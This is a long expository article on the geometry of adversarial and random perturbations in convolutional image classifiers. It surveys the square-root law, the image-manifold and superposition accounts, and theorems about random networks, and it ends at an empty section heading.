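# How adversarial and random perturbations travel through convolutional image classifiers

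## Perturbations, image manifolds and the rival explanations

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "truck". Convolutional neural networks do this very accurately on ordinary photographs, but a change computed for the purpose can make them return a different label. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and it is usually too faint for a person to see. A random perturbation of the same size, which looks like faint static, usually does not change the label. Researchers have known of this difference since 2013 and still disagree about its cause. An image can be altered slightly in an enormous number of directions, and much of the disagreement is about which of them a network responds to and how they relate to the ways real photographs differ from each other.

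### Images as points, networks as chains of layers

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), which usually run from 0 to 1. A 32 by 32 image, the size in the standard test dataset CIFAR-10, has 3,072 of them. A 224 by 224 image, a common size for networks trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, has 150,528. If each number is a coordinate, the image is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a perturbation is a vector added to that point.

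The size of a perturbation depends on the norm, the rule used to measure it. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. A perturbation that changes every value by 2/255, two steps on the usual brightness scale, has an L-infinity size of 2/255 on any image. Its L2 length, however, is about 0.43 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 3.0 on a 224 by 224 colour image. Calling a perturbation "small" therefore means little without the norm and the image size.

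A neural network is a chain of layers. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the geometry of the subject, uses z₀ = x for the input and z_t for each layer's output, which is computed from the outputs before it. A typical layer applies a linear operation and then a simple nonlinear one, such as replacing every negative number with zero. In a convolutional network, the linear operation consists of small filters. A 3 by 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights. It computes a weighted sum of the patch beneath it, then slides to the next position and applies the same weights again. Sixty-four such filters need 1,728 weights, whereas connecting every input value to every output of that layer with a separate weight would take about 200 million. This saving assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern is worth detecting wherever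 it appears in a picture.

Each layer also outputs a list of numbers, so an image is a point in that layer's space. This point is the image's representation at that layer. The number of dimensions varies between layers; the last representation in ResNet-18, a widely used network, has 512. The network computes one score per class from the last representation, and the highest score gives the label. A perturbation of the input displaces the representation at every later layer, and we can measure the displacement at each one. Raw lengths at different layers are in different units, so comparing them requires dividing each by a reference distance, such as the typical distance between two natural images at the same layer.

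### Distance to the decision boundary

A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions with different labels. The decision boundary is the surface where these regions meet, and a perturbation changes the label only if it moves the image across it.

A random perturbation is usually made by drawing independent Gaussian noise for every colour value and scaling the result to a fixed length, without using any information about the network. An adversarial perturbation is found by a search that uses the network. Some searches look for the shortest vector r for which x + r gets a different label from the image x, and the length of r gives a distance to the boundary. Others fix a budget ε and look for the r, no longer than ε, that most increases the loss, a measure of how badly the scores fit the true label that is reduced during training. These searches give an error rate at the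 stated size. Neither result is exact in a deep network, because an attack finds a perturbation that works but not necessarily the best one, so the true boundary may be closer than the reported one.

Most of these searches rely on the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each colour value rises. For a small r,

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + r · ∇ℓ(x).

Among vectors of the same L2 length, the one along the gradient makes the last term largest, so the gradient is locally the most sensitive direction. Under an L-infinity budget, the best choice is to move every colour value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. The approximation ignores curvature but works well near real images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that in most networks the gradient and the shortest L2 adversarial perturbation point in nearly the same direction. In a slice along two random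 directions, by contrast, the boundary usually appears far from the image.

### The first reports

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the same year that Biggio and colleagues published related evasion attacks on classifiers. Szegedy's team chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest L2 perturbation that would produce it while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Because they could not solve this exactly, they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label, and tuned the weight by line search. The method succeeded on every image they tried. On AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet, the root-mean-square change per colour value averaged about 0.0065 over 64 images, less than two brightness steps out of 255.

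The comparison with random noise used small handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel reduced the accuracy of two networks, each with two hidden layers, to 0%. Larger Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors in either network. Even at a standard deviation of 1, where a person can hardly read the digits, accuracy was still 51%. Noise at that level has an L2 norm of about 28, compared with less than 2 for the adversarial changes. Both networks were fully connected, not convolutional. For AlexNet, which is convolutional, the evidence at that point consisted of examples, with no matching noise test.

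The perturbations also transferred between networks. Those computed for the larger of the two digit networks fooled the smaller one on 20.3% of images, so their effect could not depend entirely on one network's weights. Szegedy and colleagues still described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, rejected earlier guesses that extreme nonlinearity makes networks vulnerable. Their simpler explanation was that networks behave too much like linear functions. Adding a perturbation η to the input of a linear unit with weight vector w changes its output by w · η. If every entry of η has size ε and the same sign as the matching weight, the output changes by εmn, where n is the number of dimensions and m the average size of a weight. The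 total change therefore grows in proportion to n, while the change per pixel stays tiny. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the sum grows only with the square root of n.

The argument led to a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every colour value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. In the best-known demonstration, a network classified an image as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the perturbed version as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% of images perturbed this way. The success of such a crude step is decent evidence that networks are close to linear near real images.

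In the same paper, adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images with their correct labels, cut the error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, training on random noise within the same per-pixel limit left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. A random vector has, on average, no component along the direction that causes the errors, so training on noise rarely includes the cases the network needs to learn.

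Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy varied ε along the attack direction and found unbroken stretches of misclassified points rather than isolated pockets. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues strengthened the case against pockets in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), which tested 100 CIFAR-10 images on two convolutional networks of the ResNet family. For each image, they located the nearest boundary point they could find, then the nearest in a direction perpendicular to the first, and continued for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and random directions within the resulting subspace mostly met the boundary at similar distances. An ordinary image therefore has many dimensions in which the boundary is close. But 50 is only 1.6% of the 3,072 input dimensions, so a typical random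 direction can still be harmless.

### The image manifold and its stand-ins

A 32 by 32 grid filled with random colours almost always looks like static. Natural images take up a tiny part of the space of possible images, and they vary in comparatively few ways, such as an object turning, the light changing or the camera moving closer. Researchers usually assume that natural images lie near an image manifold, a curved surface whose dimension k is much smaller than the dimension d of the full space. At any image on the manifold, the on-manifold directions run along the surface and lead to other plausible images, while the off-manifold directions are perpendicular to it. Every perturbation is the sum of an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part, and the squared L2 lengths of the two parts add up to the squared L2 length of the perturbation.

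Such percentages can be misleading unless they are compared with the chance baseline, the value that the same measurement gives for random directions. On average, a random direction has only a share k/d of its squared length on the manifold. If k were 50 and d were 3,072, that share would be 1.6%, and a typical random vector would be more than 98% off-manifold. An adversarial perturbation that was 95% off-manifold would then be more closely aligned with the manifold than a typical random vector.

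Nobody has a formula for the manifold of natural images, and even its dimension is uncertain, so every measurement of what is on or off it uses a stand-in. The crudest is a flat space built from principal components. Researchers subtract the average image from a dataset, then find the direction along which the images vary most, the perpendicular direction along which they vary most after that, and so on. They treat the span of the leading components as the on-manifold directions and the trailing components as the off-manifold ones. This is easy to compute and needs no neural network, but a flat space fits a curved surface badly. For example, a photograph shifted by a few pixels is still a photograph, but averaging it with the original produces a double exposure. The span of the leading components contains many such blends, while some of the fine detail of real images falls in the trailing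 components.

Another option is to train a second network to compress or generate images and treat the images it can produce as the manifold, but this introduces that network's errors. A third is to use artificial images whose manifold is known by construction, though these are less realistic. Two studies can disagree about whether perturbations leave the manifold simply because they used different stand-ins for it.

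### Four accounts

**Off-manifold.** Training constrains how a network responds along the image manifold, but hardly constrains how it responds perpendicular to it. Whatever slope the network happens to have in those perpendicular directions survives training, and an attacker can use it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had earlier remarked that such models behave reasonably only on a thin manifold around the training data. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) gives the fullest version of this explanation. In its model, the decision boundary runs close alongside the image manifold and bends around the training images in shallow dimples, so the shortest way across the boundary is mostly perpendicular to the manifold. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel also tested this claim by measurement.

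*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to predictive features in the data. It defines a feature as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to mean zero and unit variance. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary has chosen the worst allowed perturbation of each image. Some features are useful but not robust because they are faint patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using them. In the main supporting experiment, networks trained on adversarially perturbed, seemingly mislabelled images classified ordinary images well.

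**High dimension.** *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) and *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) argue from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If a region covers half the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, nearly all of the remaining surface lies within a few multiples of 1/√d of that region, measured in radii. Smaller regions need a somewhat wider margin. So if a classifier errs on even a small fixed fraction of inputs, almost every correctly classified input has an error close by. The argument needs inputs that spread out over all the dimensions, and it is not obvious that natural images do. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a related theorem that does not involve images. It shows that convolutional networks with random, untrained weights have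 adversarial perturbations of L2 length on the order of ‖x‖/√d, and that a single gradient step can reach them. This makes it hard to attribute all of the vulnerability to training data, though the theorem does not cover trained networks.

A layer with m dimensions can represent more than m features if it gives them directions that are not quite perpendicular, which is called superposition. Reading off one feature then returns its own activation plus interference from every other active feature that overlaps with it. Few features are active at once in natural images, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can nudge many overlapping features together until it is large. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that vulnerability to adversarial attack more than tripled as superposition formed in a tiny artificial network, but they hesitated to say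 how much of the effect carries over to practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggested that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but conceded that they could not alter it directly in a real network.

The interference account has the least evidence from convolutional networks so far. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with vision transformers and compressed the last representation into a few dimensions. With two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would disturb the uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but do not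 claim that it is necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that the attack formula from the toy models does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

### Where the accounts overlap and where they part

More than one of these explanations can be true. Stevinson and colleagues expect perturbations that exploit interference to lie off the image manifold, because natural images do not activate features in the required combinations. Ilyas and colleagues say their findings leave room for other causes, and they cite adversarial examples Nakkiran constructed that exploit no predictive feature. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the success of training on mislabelled images, proposing that the perturbations encode interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right. A measurement on a single trained network will often fit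 several of these explanations.

The rival explanations are easier to distinguish when someone changes the data, the architecture or the training and observes how the sensitivity changes. The table lists what follows from the simplest version of each explanation. Some entries are inferences from an explanation's logic, and a defender could qualify them.

| Account | Altered data | Altered architecture | Altered training |
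|---|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | Extra input dimensions that carry no information add unconstrained directions, so sensitivity rises | Matters through the slope it leaves where the data impose nothing | Adversarial training reduces the off-manifold slope; the boundary stays broadly similar |
| Predictive features | Without the faint patterns in the images, ordinary training gives a more robust network | Designs that learn the same patterns share perturbations | Adversarial training makes the network give up faint patterns, possibly at a cost in accuracy |
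| High dimension | Dimension, spread of the inputs and error rate matter; picture content hardly does | Little effect at an equal error rate | Robustness stays limited while errors remain |
| Interference | Which features occur together decides which directions overlap | Narrower layers force more overlap and raise sensitivity | Adversarial training reduces overlap |

Each account allows adversarial training to help somewhat, so the fact that it helps does little to distinguish them. They disagree about what changes inside the network. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel claim that the dimples get deeper while the boundary stays similar, whereas on the predictive-feature account the network comes to rely on different patterns. The dimple model also implies that training on random noise should deepen the dimples and so help against attacks. This seems to conflict with the 2014 control experiment,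 in which training on noise did almost nothing, although noise much larger than the attack might work better.

Interventions that hold several quantities fixed are more informative. Multiplying every image by the same random rotation matrix preserves the number of dimensions, all L2 distances and all class information, but spreads each pixel's content across the whole grid. If a convolutional network trained on the rotated images differs in sensitivity from one trained on the originals, neither dimension nor class information can explain the difference, which suggests that it comes from how well local filters fit the layout of the image.

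## What theory says about random and worst-case directions

The simplest classifier is linear. For two classes, it computes f(x) = w · x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant, and the sign of the result decides the class. The boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. Modern image classifiers are more complex, but in 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used linear units to explain why random noise has much less effect than an attack. Their argument can be expressed in terms of distances to the boundary using simple geometry.

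### The square-root law

Since a perturbation r changes the output by w · r, the shortest way to bring the output to zero is to move straight along w, which takes a step of length

r* = |f(x)| / ‖w‖.

A step of length t in another direction, given by the unit vector v, changes the output by t‖w‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between v and w. The boundary therefore lies at a distance of r*/|cos θ| along v.

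For any set of d perpendicular axes that includes one along w, the squared cosines of the angles between v and the axes add up to 1. If v is random, it is equally likely to point in any direction, so each squared cosine averages 1/d. A typical |cos θ| is therefore about 1/√d, which puts the boundary about √d times farther away along v than along w. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image (d = 150,528).

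Distances along individual directions vary a good deal around these values. For d = 3,072 the median distance is about 82 r*. One direction in twenty meets the boundary within 28 r*, and another one in twenty meets it only beyond 880 r*. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which proved the law for linear classifiers, accounts for this spread by using the largest sphere around an image on which at most a chosen fraction of points changes label. The radius of that sphere grows as √d r*.

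The law is simplest in the L2 norm. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the same scaling for a wider range of noise, provided that the weight vector is random. The L-infinity norm shows why a condition on the weights is necessary. There, the ratio between random and worst-case distances is roughly the sum of the absolute weights divided by their L2 length. This is √d if all the weights are equal in size, but only 1 if the classifier depends on a single pixel, in which case random noise is about as harmful as an attack.

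The law fixes a ratio but does not determine r*. A classifier with a distant boundary would also obey the law, yet no small perturbation would fool it. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard used a toy task to show what can make r* small. One class of images contains a vertical line and the other a horizontal line. They also brightened every pixel by a small amount a in one class and darkened every pixel by a in the other. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels gets every image right, but its boundary is only √d · a away, so a faint change in overall brightness flips the label. A quadratic classifier can detect the line's orientation, and fooling it requires a visible change to the line.

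Fawzi and colleagues concluded that classifiers are vulnerable because they are not flexible enough for their task. This explanation has not held up in general, because deep networks are much more flexible than a quadratic function and are still vulnerable. However, the brightness offset is an early example of what Ilyas and colleagues later called a useful but non-robust feature.

### Semi-random noise and curved boundaries

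An attacker with only partial control over a perturbation's direction falls between the random and worst cases. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, chose a random m-dimensional subspace and looked for the shortest perturbation within it that changes the label. They called this semi-random noise because only the subspace is random.

With a flat boundary, the best available direction is along the part of w that lies inside the subspace. By the same averaging as before, that part has a length of about ‖w‖√(m/d), so the boundary is about √(d/m) r* away. Setting m = 1 gives the law for random noise, and setting m = d gives the full attack. If m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10. For a 224 by 224 colour image, searching about 1,505 random dimensions instead of one reduces the distance from about 388 r* to 10 r*.

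The theorem puts upper and lower limits on this estimate. With its failure parameter set to 0.05, the limits are within about 15% of √(d/m) r* once m reaches 250. For a single random direction they are very loose, from roughly 0.3 to 33 times √d r*, because individual directions vary widely.

This formula also gives a chance baseline for attacks confined to part of the input space. Suppose an attack may use only the 100 leading principal components of a dataset. If it reaches the decision boundary at a distance well below √(d/100) r*, the network is more sensitive to those components than to a random set of 100 directions.

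Deep networks have curved boundaries, and the extension to them needs a limit on the curvature. The paper defines curvature κ by fitting balls against the boundary from either side. At the point where the boundary bends most sharply, the radius of the largest ball that fits is 1/κ, so a flat boundary has κ = 0. The theorem then requires

κ r* ≤ 0.2 m/d,

up to a factor that is close to 1 for large m. A rough calculation shows where m/d comes from. A search in the subspace travels about √(d/m) r* before it meets the boundary, mostly sideways. Over a sideways distance t, a surface with curvature κ departs from its tangent plane by about κt²/2, which here is κr*²d/(2m). The flat estimate survives only if this departure is small compared with r*, and so only if κr* is small compared with m/d.

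When m is 1% of d, the tightest bend in the boundary must have a radius of at least about 500 r*. The requirement is far stricter for a single random direction, because the noise travels much farther. With several classes, the condition applies only to boundaries near the image, since distant classes do not affect the result.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard reported that √(d/m) r* predicted the measured distances very accurately on the deep networks of the time, and they took this as evidence that the boundaries were nearly flat. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because their curvature condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition also assumes a smooth boundary, whereas a network built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, has a boundary made of flat pieces that meet at corners. No ball fits into a corner, so κ is infinite there and, strictly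 speaking, the theorem does not apply.

There is also evidence that the classifier's curvature matters in some directions. Moosavi Dezfooli (2019), in *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*, trained networks to minimise this curvature directly, which made them about as robust as adversarial training does. That would be hard to explain if ordinary networks were almost flat in every direction an attacker might use.

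### Surviving large noise, failing small attacks

The same geometry can answer a more practical question: how likely is one random draw to expose a weakness that an attacker could exploit? Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, considered an image at distance r* from a flat boundary and noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius s around it. The probability P that the noise crosses the boundary satisfies

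P ≤ ½ (1 − r*²/s²)^(d/2).

For d = 3,072 and noise ten times as long as the shortest attack, the right-hand side is about one in ten million. It becomes substantial only as s approaches √d r* (about 55 r*), where it reaches about 30%. Someone testing a classifier with random noise may therefore need a very large number of samples to discover that a tiny perturbation would change its prediction.

Sutton and colleagues then showed that a whole dataset can behave this way while the classifier stays accurate. In their model, each class occupies a ball of radius 1, and the centres are 2ε apart. With ε = 0.05 the balls overlap almost entirely, but in 3,072 dimensions a flat boundary midway between the centres still classifies at least 98.9% of uniformly drawn points correctly. This is because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any flat slice through its centre. Nearly every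 point is therefore about 0.05 from the boundary. One step along the gradient crosses it, and the same step carries most other points of the class across, whereas random noise of moderate length almost never does. A more general version allows other data distributions and boundaries that are warped planes of limited slope.

The result depends on a margin between typical points and the boundary. Even a small margin keeps random tests from detecting the vulnerability. Sutton and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. Random noise then causes errors at a rate that does not vanish, and the contrast with adversarial perturbations disappears.

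They compared the theory with trained convolutional networks. For three datasets of small images, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes. For ImageNet, they used two standard pre-trained networks. For every image whose label their gradient-based attack could change, they tried 2,000 random perturbations and recorded whether any changed the label. The table gives results on test or validation images, with the random noise sized relative to the successful attack on the same image. For the three small-image datasets, the figures are medians over pairs of classes.

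| Dataset | Images the attack flips | Flipped by noise up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

The results broadly fit the square-root law. Noise several times as long as the adversarial perturbation is mostly harmless, and the larger ImageNet images tolerate more of it. But the results do not fit a flat boundary. If the boundary were flat, each draw of noise ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation would have a one in ten million chance of flipping the label, so 2,000 draws should flip about 0.02% of vulnerable CIFAR-10 images, but they flipped 40.57%. Perhaps the attack often missed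 the shortest perturbation, so the boundary was closer than recorded.

Another possibility is that the boundary curves around the image. Paiton and colleagues found it at similar distances throughout a 50-dimensional subspace. If the boundary were exactly r* away in every direction of such a subspace, random noise would cross it once the noise's component in the subspace reached length r*, which happens at a total length of about √(3,072/50) r*, or 8 r*. Most draws of noise of length 10 r* would then succeed. The measured success rate is lower than that but higher than a flat boundary would give, so a factor of 55 is probably too large for trained networks on CIFAR-10.

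Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on images with random noise added. Even large noise did not make the networks much less vulnerable to attack, and it lowered their accuracy considerably. This weakens the suggestion that the 2014 control experiment failed only because its noise was too small.

### Errors on concentric spheres

The arguments above apply even if the classifier makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs, but the high-dimension account starts from such mistakes. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), a retitled version of *Adversarial Spheres*, studies an artificial task in which the true classes and the data manifold are known exactly. Points of one class lie on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and points of the other lie on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre.

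A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million fresh points. An attack that could only move along the sphere, so that every point it visited belonged to the original class, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These adversarial examples lie on the data manifold by construction, so an attack can succeed without leaving it.

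The accompanying theorem links the error rate to the average distance to the nearest error. Each coordinate of a random point on a unit sphere in d dimensions is nearly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, so most points lie close to the equator, whichever axis defines it. If a classifier errs on 1% of the sphere, the errors are farthest from other points on average when they form a cap around one pole. A cap covering 1% of the surface extends down to a height of about 2.33/√d above the equator. In 500 dimensions that is 0.10, so the average point is at most about 0.10 from an error. At an error rate of one in ten million, the average distance can be at most about 0.23, not much more than the 0.18 that the attack found.

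Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes. The measured distance to the nearest error was always close to the maximum possible for the network's error rate. On this task, then, the errors are not unusually badly placed, and moving them much farther away would require a much lower error rate.

A network that squares its hidden activations always has a boundary that is an ellipsoid centred on the origin. It classifies the spheres perfectly if every half-axis of the ellipsoid has a length between 1 and 1.3. When the network was trained on unlimited data, all 500 half-axes were in this range and no adversarial examples remained. With a million training points, more than half were outside it, but random testing found no errors because the deviations cancel out for a typical point. Adversarial examples on the spheres therefore depend on the amount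 of training data as well as on the dimension.

The argument is much harder to apply to photographs, because the d in the theorem counts only the dimensions over which the data spread out evenly. If images behaved like points on a sphere of only 50 dimensions, a 1% error rate would guarantee that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about a third of the radius, which is not a small perturbation.

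### Random convolutional networks

Another line of work fixes the image and randomizes the network's weights. For a linear classifier with random weights and no constant term, the output w · x typically has magnitude about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. The boundary is therefore about ‖x‖/√d away, and random noise needs a norm of about ‖x‖ to reach it. This gives the absolute distance to the boundary, which the square-root law does not give, at least when the weights are independent of the image.

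The distance ‖x‖/√d is the root-mean-square colour value of the image, so for a picture with values around 0.5 it is an L2 length of about 0.5 at any resolution. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly, changes each value by about 2.3 brightness steps out of 255 on a CIFAR-10 image and about a third of a step on a 224 by 224 image.

A series of theorems since 2020 has established the same scaling for random fully connected networks with several layers. Convolutional networks were harder to analyze because they reuse filter weights and so have much less independent randomness. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gave a first proof for them.

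Daniely's argument resembles the one for spheres. The input has a vector of c channel values at each position, and applying the same rotation to all these vectors gives a rotated version of the input. If the activation functions are odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z), a network gives opposite labels to an input and its negative, so neither label can cover more than half of the rotated versions. In high dimensions, almost every version is then close to one with the opposite label. Because random filter weights favour no direction, the original input is as likely as a randomly chosen version to be close to one with the opposite label.

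With odd activations, only the first layer has to be a random convolution, and the rest of the network can have any width and depth. A companion theorem covers ReLU networks of constant depth in which every layer is a random convolution. For a general input, however, the guaranteed distance is of order ‖x‖/√c, where c is the number of channels, not pixels. A colour photograph has only three channels, so the guarantee is not useful for it. The proof also does not show how to find the perturbation.

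Daniely and Mehalel removed both of these limitations in 2026 by proving the ‖x‖/√d result for single gradient steps. They showed that, with high probability, the output of a random convolutional network is below one constant and its gradient is longer than another, and that the gradient hardly changes over the short distance of the step. A single step of constant length therefore pushes the output past zero with a probability of at least 95%. This constant length is of order ‖x‖/√d because an input with d values of ordinary size has a length of order √d. Most of the proof shows that a random convolution doesn't stretch or shrink its input too much.

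Their proof requires a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU, though they conjecture that a similar proof would work for it. It also requires constant depth, and each layer must have enough channels but not many more than the layer before. A typical first layer, which goes from 3 colour channels to 64 filters, is hard to fit within these channel limits.

Still, these theorems show that a network does not need training to be vulnerable. A random network has learned nothing, so small label-changing perturbations do not require faint class patterns in the images or features squeezed together during learning. However, an untrained network's labels are arbitrary, so a perturbation only changes one meaningless label to another. Training adjusts the weights to separate the classes and could in principle move the boundary well away from the images. The theorems do not explain why it fails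 to do so.

### Weights that training never reaches

A partial answer is that training leaves some of the initial randomness in place. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved this for a small fully connected network,

N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ · x),

which sums over h hidden units. The output weights uᵢ are ±1/√h and stay fixed. Gradient descent trains the first-layer weight vectors wᵢ, which start as Gaussian noise with variance 1/d in each coordinate. All the training data lie in a flat subspace P with k dimensions, which leaves d − k dimensions perpendicular to the data.

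For one training input xⱼ, the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a multiple of xⱼ. Each update is therefore a linear combination of training inputs and lies in P, so the part of wᵢ perpendicular to P never changes. This part also has no effect on the training loss, because it contributes nothing to the output on any training input.

It does contribute as soon as an input leaves P. At a point x₀ in P, the gradient of N is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the a units that are active there, and its perpendicular part is a sum of random vectors left over from initialisation. With probability at least 1 − e^(−(d−k)/16), the length of that part is at least

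√( a(d − k) / (2hd) ).

If half of the units are active and the data fill 28 of 784 dimensions, this is about 0.49. The output on the training points closest to the boundary grows only to about log² d, because the updates become negligible once the loss is tiny. Since the slope has constant size, a perturbation of length about log² d can cancel that output. For large d, this is much shorter than the input, which has length √d.

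A steep slope alone does not prove that the label changes, because ReLU units may switch on or off along the way. The paper's main theorem therefore constructs a specific perturbation. To lower a positive output, the perturbation follows the sum of the frozen parts of all units with negative output weights, minus the sum for all units with positive ones. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so moving in this direction raises the input to every unit with a negative output weight and lowers the input to every unit with a positive one. The direction is the same for every x₀ in P, apart from its sign, and only the required length varies.

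The proof needs many more off-data dimensions than hidden units. With the stated constants and 28 data dimensions out of 784, it covers networks with at most three hidden units. Melamed and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their technique. The theorem demonstrates a mechanism, but experiments are needed to show whether it matters in networks of realistic size.

The mechanism suggests two remedies. One is to start with smaller weights. Reducing the initial variance from 1/d to about 1/d² lowers the off-data slope to at most 1/√d, so a perturbation has to be about as long as the input to change the prediction. The other is L2 regularisation, or weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights. Every training step then multiplies the frozen parts by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty, and the data produce no gradient to offset this. The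 process can be slow. With ηλ = 0.00005 and d = 3,072, the same reduction takes about 87,000 steps. Image classifiers are routinely trained with weight decay and remain vulnerable, so either it often acts too weakly or these frozen parts are not the main problem.

Melamed and colleagues tested the smaller initialisation on three-layer networks, using random points from a sphere with 28 dimensions inside a 784-dimensional space and, as a second dataset, MNIST digits reduced to their 32 leading principal components. They divided the initial first-layer weights by various factors, trained the networks and attacked 200 random points in each case. Some attacks could move points only within the data subspace, some only perpendicular to it, and some in any direction.

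Smaller initial weights increased the distance to the boundary for perpendicular and unrestricted attacks, but made almost no difference for attacks within the data subspace. The gain against unrestricted attacks suggests that they had relied on the leftover off-data slope. In separate tests on a handful of points in two and three dimensions, both remedies moved the boundary visibly away from the data in the perpendicular direction.

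The reduced MNIST task fits the theory's assumptions better than real images do. Melamed and colleagues report that 86 components are needed to capture 90% of the variance of MNIST, so keeping only 32 discards more than a tenth of it and makes the data exactly flat. For CIFAR-10, 216 components capture 95% of the variance, and the remaining 5% is spread over more than 2,800 directions. Weights along those directions receive only weak updates, so they may stay close to their initial values without being frozen. Curved manifolds add a further complication, because a direction perpendicular to the data at one image may run along the data at another. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

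How this argument applies to convolutional networks is also an open question, because convolution changes its first step. Each update to a 3 by 3 colour filter combines image patches rather than whole images. The filter has only 27 weights, and the patches in a large set of photographs vary in all 27 directions, though very unevenly, so no part of the filter is exactly perpendicular to the training data. If training leaves a convolutional network with excess slope off the image manifold, that slope more likely comes from directions in which patches vary very little than from directions in which they do not vary at all.

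## Where perturbations point in pixel space

Papers on adversarial examples often report that the perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the image manifold. A typical random vector is also nearly perpendicular to it, so these papers need to report the result for random vectors as a baseline.

### The chance baseline

A random unit vector in D dimensions has, on average, a fraction k/D of its squared length in a given k-dimensional subspace. Its projection onto that subspace therefore has a typical length of about √(k/D). This length equals the cosine of the angle between the vector and the subspace.

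With D = 3,072 and k = 30, the length is 0.099 and the angle is 84.3 degrees. About 95% of random vectors fall between 83 and 86 degrees. An adversarial perturbation at 84 degrees to a 30-dimensional manifold would therefore be about as aligned with the manifold as a random vector is. An angle clearly closer to 90 degrees would be evidence that the perturbation is less aligned with the manifold than a random vector.

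Some studies report the share of a perturbation's length that lies inside a subspace, and others report the share of its squared length. The chance baseline is √(k/D) for length and k/D for squared length, or 9.9% and 1.0% in this example. Comparing a share of length with the baseline for squared length can make a chance result look like a real effect.

This calculation depends only on the relative orientation of the vector and the subspace, so a randomly placed subspace gives the same answer for any perturbation, including an adversarial one. The baseline therefore directly tests the objection that a subspace unrelated to natural images might produce the same figures.

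### How the dimpled manifold model describes training

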